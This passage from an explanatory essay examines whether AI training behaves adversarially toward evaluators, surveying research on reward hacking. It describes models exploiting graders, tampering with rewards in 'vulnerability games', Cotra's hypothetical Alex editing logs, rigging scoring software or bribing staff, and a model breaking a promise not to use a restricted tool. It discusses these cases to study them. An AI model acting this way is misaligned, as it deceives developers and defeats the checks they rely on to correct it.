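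The safety research organisation FAR.AI comes closest to applying the label to training itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates how likely a model is to exploit a "helper" system that trains or checks it. The ratings are openly subjective:

| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
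| Imitation of demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditing a model without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

FAR.AI argues that exploiting the helper is part of the training objective in reinforcement learning, whereas the closest equivalent in imitation learning is overfitting to the demonstrations, which is fairly benign. FAR.AI also says the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss on random batches of data.

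The main evidence that evaluators have flaws to exploit comes from attacks on trained systems. In 2022, researchers trained a policy to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacking policy won 97% of its games, though training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This shows how much an ordinary training process can find when it is directed at finding a weakness. With so little training, the attacker was unlikely to win by playing better Go, much as a policy trained on questions it can never solve can earn reward only through exploits. Training pushes a policy less strongly toward exploits when it can also earn reward by solving the questions.

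### Adapting after a fix

Quintin Pope objects to the label mainly because training doesn't adapt the way an attacker does. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he responds to Yudkowsky's advice that AI researchers should adopt the "security mindset" of people who defend computers. Pope argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers change their methods. He says a technique that gives a model good values 99% of the time will keep working, because gradient descent doesn't respond by changing its inductive biases, its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others.

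Pope accepts that AI has real adversaries, such as users who craft prompts to make a chatbot break its rules, and that a badly misaligned model would be one too. But he argues that the possibility of such a model in the future doesn't make today's training adversarial, and that the laws governing training are not "thinking back" at the developer.

Pope is right about what happens from one training run to the next, provided the next run starts from a fresh model, because the algorithm doesn't record that a technique worked last time. Within a single run, fixing an exploit can bring on another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that a policy had exploited, a different one took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. The update rule had no information about the fix, even though the new pattern looks like a response to it. The policy was already producing that pattern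 and the judge was already rewarding it, so it spread once the first was blocked.

Pope's 99% is a share of whole training runs. For an evaluator or a filter, a figure like that usually means the share of bad answers it catches, and which ones it misses matters a great deal, as with the monitors' blind spots. If the filter catches every kind of exploit except one, that kind keeps its full reward. If that kind is 100 times rarer than the exploit that would otherwise have come first, it takes about 100 times as long to become common. An attacker would go straight to the missed exploit, while training would reach it late, or not at all if the run ends first.

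A developer who knows only that a filter catches 99% of exploits on a fixed test set can't tell whether the exploits it misses are scattered or all of one kind.

Some of Pope's critics agree with him that gradient descent is neutral and isn't trying to trick anybody. But they argue that training still searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well, so whoever chooses the loss and the data has to think about what a search would find. On this view, the security mindset is useful for choosing what to optimize. Pope and these critics still disagree about how many choices of loss and data would produce a model that works against its developers.

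Developers also often continue training the same model, which weakens the point about a fresh start, because the weights retain what the model learned earlier even though the update rule has no memory. Beigi and colleagues' model, for example, returned to exploitation much faster than it had first learned it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four "vulnerability games", each with a built-in loophole, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk*, which appears to be another version of the same study, reports that the strategies carried over to new tasks and could pass from one model to another through training data alone. A policy trained against a new evaluator may therefore have already learned to exploit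 others.

People can also adapt models to an evaluator through their own decisions. FAR.AI points out that a tool meant only for checking a model comes under some optimization pressure if developers use its results to decide whether to abort a run or change the settings. Suppose that half of a developer's training runs produce a model that exploits its evaluator, that a final check misses 10% of these models, and that the developer keeps retraining until one passes. About 9% of the models that pass are exploiters. If 99% of runs produce exploiters, about 91% of the models that pass are exploiters. The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-n selection with a test suite, except that the developer is selecting models instead of answers.

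FAR.AI also warns that a policy may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it. This is a risk when people label new answers too rarely.

### Planning against the evaluator

The update rule itself does no planning. The policy gradient doesn't need a model of the evaluator, and even methods such as ReFL use only the slope of the evaluator's score at the current output. Pope compares a trained network to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. The comparison also fits the training process.

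Search makes Turner and Baker's exemption harder to defend. One critic of Turner brought up AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which combines a network that estimates how good a position is with a search through possible moves. The deeper the search goes, the more often it reaches the end of the game, where the real result replaces the network's estimate. In the critic's view, the network merely stores the results of earlier searches, and the system as a whole optimizes the reward. Go programs of this type would give up territory when ahead to make the win safer, because the reward depended on winning, not on the margin.

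Turner replied that searching with a learned estimate is different from searching on the reward signal itself, and that he would accept the description if most of the optimization came from searching on the reward signal. By that standard, the description fits much of inference-time search, because the evaluator's own score decides which branch the program extends. The exact search that returned empty translations is one example. It planned only in the sense that it compared possible translations, and it had no representation of how the scoring worked or why an empty string scored well.

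In reinforcement learning, the policy is the part of the training process that could plan. If it models the evaluator, it can sample exploits deliberately, and its propensity for an exploit can be high from the start. Ajeya Cotra's *Appendices* (Cold Takes, 2022) describe what such a policy might try. A model called Alex, trained by a fictional company on human feedback and automated rewards, could edit the log of its actions before anyone reviews it, alter the scoring software so that a thumbs-down counts as a thumbs-up, or bribe an employee. Cotra argues that even an exploratory attempt would be reinforced if it succeeded, because training would immediately strengthen whatever inclinations produced it. A later penalty might not be enough to reverse them.

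She calls this more speculative than her worry about a model that plays on human biases. Such openings may be rare, ordinary ways of earning reward may be easier, and people would treat a discovered attempt as a serious violation. Her mechanism is selection, since the update works the same way whether the attempt was planned or accidental. But a single success changes the policy only slightly, and the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' main runs each collected hundreds of rewards before they took hold. Bribing an employee several hundred times is less plausible than doing it once, although related actions could reinforce each other through shared parameters.

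Christiano argues that in a system that understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to select the first over time. Turner's defenders answer that reward alone often can't separate the two policies, because one that does the task and gets rewarded as a side effect earns just as much wherever the evaluator is right.

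The reward-seeking policy's advantage depends on how often the evaluator makes errors the policy can predict. If the evaluator makes such errors on 2% of questions and the policy earns one extra point on each, its average advantage is 0.02. In the two-output model, the policy would take about 50 times as long to spread as an exploit with the same starting share and an advantage of 1. Making the evaluator more accurate would delay it further. This assumes the two policies are otherwise equally good, which may not hold if thinking about the evaluator also helps with resolving ambiguous instructions.

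*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, proposes that even harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The "grader gap" is the difference between how often the two copies wrote comprehensions. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

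Across three neutral features of coding style, this gap tended to grow from the early to the late stages of the reinforcement learning that went into OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap stayed close to zero when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, so the change was specific to graders rather than a general increase in obedience. The gap was also larger in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards, averaging 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

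The effect went beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. Whether the late version of the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finished work. This belief made little difference to the early version.

This is good evidence that training can produce a policy that acts on its beliefs about the evaluator, which is part of what planning requires. It is weaker evidence of planning against the evaluator, because writing the kind of code a grader is said to favor doesn't fool the grader, and the researchers supplied the belief about what it favors. In OpenAI's separate study of how o3 came to reason about grading, the model sometimes searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there, but successful reward hacking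 across the training environments stayed very low over the same period.

Højmark and colleagues note that a model can also exploit its evaluator through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how it earns reward. By the end of some runs, Lyu and colleagues' small policy was submitting a single bracket for problem after problem.
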